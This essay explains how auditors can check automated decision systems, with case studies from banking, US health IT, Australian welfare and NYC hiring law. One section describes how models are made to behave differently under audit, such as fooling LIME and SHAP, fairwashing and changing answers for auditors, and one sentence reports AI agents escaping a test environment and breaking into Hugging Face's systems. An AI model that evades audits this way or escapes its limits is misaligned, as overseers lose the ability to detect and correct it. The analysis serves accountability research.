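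Governments also publish documents about their own systems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should enter in a public register, such as a tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated decision system. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. A benefit claimant could learn from such documents that a system exists and what checks to expect, but would need their own decision record to find out whether those checks took place.

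### The US rules on health prediction tools

Hospitals use software to predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis. Since January 2025, US developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each prediction tool the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and how well it performs. Developers didn't always have to point out gaps in this information. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that the responsible agency chose not to finalise a proposal for software to indicate clearly when facts from other parties were unavailable.

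In October 2026, the agency published a rule that removes the requirement, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria. The agency removed only 14, but it kept its plan to drop the 31 facts.

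The agency argued that doctors rarely opened this information while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It estimated that the whole rule would save $1.55 billion. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety. This is a good objection, because the information can help a hospital choose a tool even if nobody reads it at the bedside. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but small ones may have less bargaining power.

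A doctor who read all 31 facts still wouldn't have learned that one patient's albumin result was an estimate. The rule that introduced those facts also required something closer to a decision record. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), certified software had to be able to export users' feedback on the tools, including the action taken, the user and the date.

Records from another US health programme show what case data can add. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinical staff had reviewed them. If staff changed only the requests that the AI hadn't approved, they reversed

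(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) ≈ 58%

of those. Nobody could have calculated this from a description of the tool, or from records that contained only the final decisions. The public learned of it because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### What the records cost

Storage is a small problem if the bank is selective about what it records, though Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything could require vast amounts of it. At 10 kilobytes each, a million decision records would take up 10 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone can store. Old models and training data take up more space, but the bank needs only one copy of them for each model version.

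Privacy is a bigger concern, because the records bring together details of people's finances, health or work. Cobbe and colleagues point out that leaked records could harm people, and that the records might interest the police or surveillance agencies. The bank can limit who sees them and log every access. It should eventually delete them, but not while the applicant can still challenge the decision.

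Software can fill in most of the loan record, so staff mainly need to write down the reasons for human actions. If officers reviewed 5,000 files a year and spent two minutes on each reason, the writing would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. In a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, Chappidi and colleagues found that 87% of their organisations recorded information automatically, while 47% still kept some records by hand.

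In the same survey, 23 people reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record keeping. One described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet performance targets and changed them back after an audit. The bank can make this harder by preserving every earlier version of a record and giving a copy to another department. But 50 of the 58 people who had seen record keeping change their organisation considered the changes positive.

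Legal risk may be an organisation's strongest reason to keep poor records. The entry "Staff check: breached" is close to an admission, and a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have it written down. In the survey, 16% of people said their organisation had to record information it would rather not record.

However, a bank without records also can't prove that it followed its rules. Suppose staff properly check 95 of every 100 incomplete files before a refusal, and all 100 applicants complain that nobody checked. Good records would help the bank answer 95 of those complaints and count against it in the other five. An organisation that usually breaks its rules has less to gain from records, and has good reason to keep none unless the law requires them.

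## How can an auditor find what the explanations left out?

An auditor can compare thousands of letters with the records behind them, while a refused loan applicant can at best show what happened in their own case.

### Six checks on the bank's refusals

The simplest check is to draw a random sample of refusal letters and compare each one with its decision record. If the record shows a filled-in value or a breached rule that the letter doesn't mention, the explanation is incomplete. This would catch both the blank job field and the skipped staff check, provided the bank recorded them. In case it didn't, the auditor should also check evidence that the scoring software didn't produce, such as the original application forms.

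The auditor then reruns the same decisions with the recorded inputs, model version and cut-off. The refused applicant should score 55 again. A different score might mean that somebody changed an input afterwards or that the bank used another version of the model. A matching score is weak evidence that the decision was right, because the model will produce 55 every time it receives a 4 in the job field.

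To find out how much the 4 mattered, the auditor replaces it with plausible values, such as 100 job lengths drawn at random from applicants who filled in the field, and counts how many turn the refusal into an approval. If 300 refused files have a blank job field and an average of 10% of the draws reverse each refusal, about 30 of those applicants would probably have passed with their true figures. This estimate assumes that people who leave the field blank have typical job histories, which the auditor can test by phoning some of them.

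An auditor can find doubtful refusals by retraining the model on resampled data. The auditor trains 20 models that perform equally well, each on a different resample, and counts how many would have approved the loan in each sampled file. The auditor then checks whether the refusal letter mentioned any doubt.

Next, the auditor compares the bank's actual use of the system with its approved limits. Some breaches are easy to find by looking at many decisions together. If the approved pass mark is 60 but nobody who scored between 60 and 64 has received a loan since March, somebody has probably raised the pass mark. The auditor can also use access logs to check whether staff opened incomplete files before the refusals went out.

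Finally, the auditor compares the grounds of successful appeals with the reasons first given. If 40 of the 50 applicants who won their appeals did so by proving their job history, and none of the bank's letters to them had mentioned job history, the bank has been leading people to check the wrong information for errors.

### How many letters should the auditor inspect?

Suppose 2% of the bank's letters hide a gap and inspection always detects it. The chance that a random letter is clean is 0.98, so the chance of finding at least one hidden gap among n letters is

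1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 149 letters, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 0.95. The number of letters the bank sends hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Inspection is rarely perfect. If it detects only a share d of the hidden gaps, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.02d)ⁿ, and the auditor needs more letters:

| Share of hidden gaps that inspection detects | Letters needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
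|---|---|
| 100% | 149 |
| 80% | 186 |
| 50% | 299 |
| 10% | 1,497 |

If the bank's software never flags filled-in values and the auditor has no other evidence, d is zero for that gap and no sample is large enough to reveal it.

Finding no incomplete letters in a sample doesn't prove that all the letters are complete. If the bank sent 50,000 refusals and the auditor checked 149 and found nothing missing, as many as 1,000 of the others could plausibly still be incomplete. A sample of this size also gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is. If three of the 149 letters were incomplete, the rate in the sample would be 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to nearly 6%.

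The auditor can save work by checking letters about files that are likely to have gaps. Suppose 5% of files are incomplete and 40% of the letters about those files don't mention the missing information, so 2% of all letters have this fault. An auditor who reads six randomly chosen letters about incomplete files has a 95% chance of finding at least one with the fault. This method relies on the bank's own list of incomplete files, which may miss some, so the auditor still needs to check some letters about the other files.

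Appealed cases can misrepresent refusals as a whole, although they are easier to audit because the bank has already collected the evidence. Suppose 400 refused applicants left a field blank, and the bank told half of them about it. If 100 of the applicants who were told appeal, but only 10 of those who weren't, an auditor who looks only at the 110 appeals will find that the bank disclosed the blank in 91% of them, when it did so in 50% of all 400 cases. Appeals can also make the bank look worse than it is. People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed may be much higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong.

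### Explanations designed to mislead

These checks work best when the omissions come from neglect. A bank that wants to hide a biased model can make its explanations look harmless. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated one way to do this, using software that recognised the artificial cases LIME and SHAP create and sent them to a harmless model, while a biased model handled the real cases.

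They tested it on data about 6,172 US defendants, 1,994 communities and about 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used only race or, for the loans, only gender. Yet standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. A bank could hide a weak model the same way, by having the harmless model rely on sensible factors such as income.

*Fairwashing* (2019) describes another method, in which a company explains a complicated model with a simple substitute that mostly agrees with it but looks fairer. Suppose a bank's model approves 20 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitute that approves the same applicants plus five more women has a gap of only 10 points, and the bank could truthfully advertise its explanation as 95% faithful because the two models agree in 95 of the 100 cases.

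Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such substitutes could also justify later unfair decisions about other people, including decisions by other models. They suggest calculating the least and most unfair a faithful substitute could look. In the example, another substitute that agrees in 95 cases could refuse five more women and have a gap of 30 points. Because the gap could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points, the auditor should give little weight to the substitute the bank chose.

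A bank can also lie about the decisions themselves. In a typical fairness audit, the auditor sends test applications and compares the approval rates of two groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves that the number of answers a bank must change to pass is at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

rounded up. With a gap of 20 points, a limit of 10 and 50 people in each group, this is 0.10 × 50 = 5. The bank could approve five more women in its answers to the auditor and go on refusing women like them.

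Newer methods of hiding discrimination are subtler. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that makes LIME use different sets of similar cases for auditors and for affected people. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that choosing among true counterfactuals can also hide discrimination, because there is often one that leaves out a sensitive characteristic.

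### What access does an auditor need?

Researchers have tried to make explanation tools harder to fool. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, proposes a defence against attacks like the one by Slack and colleagues. But an auditor can avoid much of the problem by relying less on explanations. The biased models in that attack still discriminated against real applicants, so those applicants' approval rates would have revealed the bias. The auditor can also detect whether a bank changes its answers for the audit by resubmitting old applications and comparing the answers with the letters the bank sent at the time.

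For new test applications, an auditor has nothing to compare. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well an auditor could spot changed answers in that situation. They trained 1,500 small models and had a simulated developer sometimes report the answer to a different input. A neural network acted as the auditor and tried to pick out the false answers. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.50.

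The auditor scored about 0.50 when it saw only the models' yes-or-no answers, no matter how many it saw. Access to each model's raw score raised this by an average of 0.08, and access to its internal calculations raised it by roughly another 0.11, to about 0.69, which is a real improvement but far from reliable detection. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

Access to a model's internals mattered much less for measuring unfairness when the answers to queries were honest. In a test with 1,650 models, going from 4 queries to 100 generally reduced the error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is the difference between two average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another,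 such as allowing more queries in exchange for less access. However, they used small models with only five inputs, and a better detection method might need less access.

Detectors of lies by large language models could matter where such models write the explanations. In one set of tests, detectors with full access and the most training data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who buys a lie detector should therefore ask which kinds of lies it was trained on.

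*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines what auditors can detect as companies disclose more. An auditor with both the code and the training data can detect that somebody edited the model by hand. But if the company trained many equally good models and picked the one that suited it, rerunning the code on that data only reproduces the chosen model.

| What the auditor receives | What it can expose | What can stay hidden |
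|---|---|---|
| Answers to test applications | Unequal treatment, if the answers are honest | Answers changed for the audit |
| The model's internal calculations as well | Some changed answers | Whether somebody edited the model |
| Code and training data | Edits to the model | A model picked because it suited the company |
| A dated log of every model the company trained | How the company picked its model | Models it left out of the log |

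The auditor can find the loan applicant's blank field and skipped check without any of this, using just the application form, the letter and an access log.

### An audit that found an unlawful rule in the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires people on unemployment payments to do tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Outsourced job agencies record most failures. People with repeated failures enter a "penalty zone", where officials at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decide whether they had a reasonable excuse. After a third failure in that zone, they can lose their payment for at least four weeks.

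Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for that third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in each case. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people by July 2024.

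The reason given in the standard letter was that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. This could be true, but readers couldn't tell that nobody had made the further decision the law required. The three gaps can occur without a malfunction. Here the software followed its instructions exactly, but the instructions were out of date.

Both agencies had quality checks. The employment department tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, and Services Australia looked for decisions that the law didn't support. But both agencies assumed that the automated step was lawful, so they had no reason to question it. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. An auditor of the bank could make the same mistake by checking whether decisions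 follow the bank's rules but not whether those rules are lawful.

In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. It found that the software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law.

### Missing information in the same scheme

The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), looked at the decisions that led people to the penalty zone. Before someone enters the zone, an official assesses whether they can do what their job plan requires. Job agencies often provided only minimal, generic background information. Between July and September 2024, officials assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% couldn't meet their requirements. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed, so the outcome depended heavily on how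 well people could explain their circumstances to a stranger.

Officials also investigated 18,170 failures that agencies had recorded against people in the penalty zone, and overturned 27% of them after talking to the person. The most common grounds were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, at 21% each. In 7% of the overturned cases, no failure had occurred. Officials investigated these failures before imposing a penalty, so the 27% is better evidence than a success rate among people who chose to appeal.

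The department could not report how many agency decisions people had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or the outcomes of complaints about the agencies. As a result, nobody could compare successful complaints with the reasons originally given for the decisions.

When it had too little data on some part of an agency's performance, it also filled the gap with a "moderate" rating, the same rating it gave agencies that had met expectations. An agency with poor results could therefore gain by supplying less evidence. The Ombudsman recommended using "not assessed" instead.

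By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80 in compensation, an average of about A$1,445 each. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department accepted all the first report's recommendations. It began recording complaint outcomes in March 2025.

### Credit cards in Hamburg and identity checks in Ontario

Data protection authorities can also impose fines. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its automated decisions refused several customers credit cards despite their good credit. A law firm's summary, Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), adds that no human oversaw the decisions and that the company gave inadequate explanations to customers who asked for them. The fine gives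 companies a reason to answer such requests properly, but it does less to help customers who never ask.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a face recognition system that verifies people's identity when they register for online government services. The province's rules require representative test data, but the auditor found that the sample in the supplier's test report was too small and did not represent the province's population. The ministry had not dealt with the gaps in the supplier's reports, and the auditor called for more testing. The supplier's report contained enough information to show that the test did not meet the province's rule, but someone at the ministry had to compare the two.

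### Who chooses the auditor?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to arrange an independent bias audit every year and publish the results (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for these audits and had found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

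In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one potential breach among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

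An organisation that pays for its own audit can also shop around. Suppose a bad system has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. If the bank hires five auditors independently and publishes only the best result, the chance that it can show a pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor, or by making companies register each audit before it starts and publish every result.

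The terms of the audit matter as much as the fee. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. A bank could impose similar terms on an auditor of its loans, although the OpenAI case did not involve decisions about individuals.

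Even public auditors, whose income doesn't come from the organisation they audit, may depend on it for information. During the Ombudsman's investigation, the employment department described an app that monitored risks in the job agencies' decisions, and later admitted that the app wasn't finished. An auditor should ask to see such a tool working. In *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, Australia's national audit office proposes to examine whether automated decisions at Centrelink are transparent and subject to suitable quality checks.

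### What affected people can see

People can't seek an audit of a system they don't know about. Australia's information commissioner reviewed what 23 federal agencies publish. Only 17% clearly disclosed using automated decision-making, according to RIMPA (2026), an association for records managers. Another 9% probably used it without disclosing it, and the public information didn't show whether the remaining 74% used it. The commissioner's report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (OAIC), suggests that agencies may sometimes have to publish the data behind a system, so that people can see what it does and doesn't consider.

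A detailed public audit may not tell someone whether a decision about them was affected. If the bank's auditor finds three faulty letters in a sample of 149 from 50,000, correcting those three leaves perhaps 1,000 others. The bank should search all its records for the same fault and write to everyone affected.

Letters telling people that a decision about them was unlawful need proper reasons too. When the Australian employment department first wrote to people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled, it didn't tell them when it had done so or give details of the decision. Its final letter to those it compensated left out the amount. For some people, more than three years had passed, and they had to find old records themselves to claim for other losses, such as penalties for missed bills.
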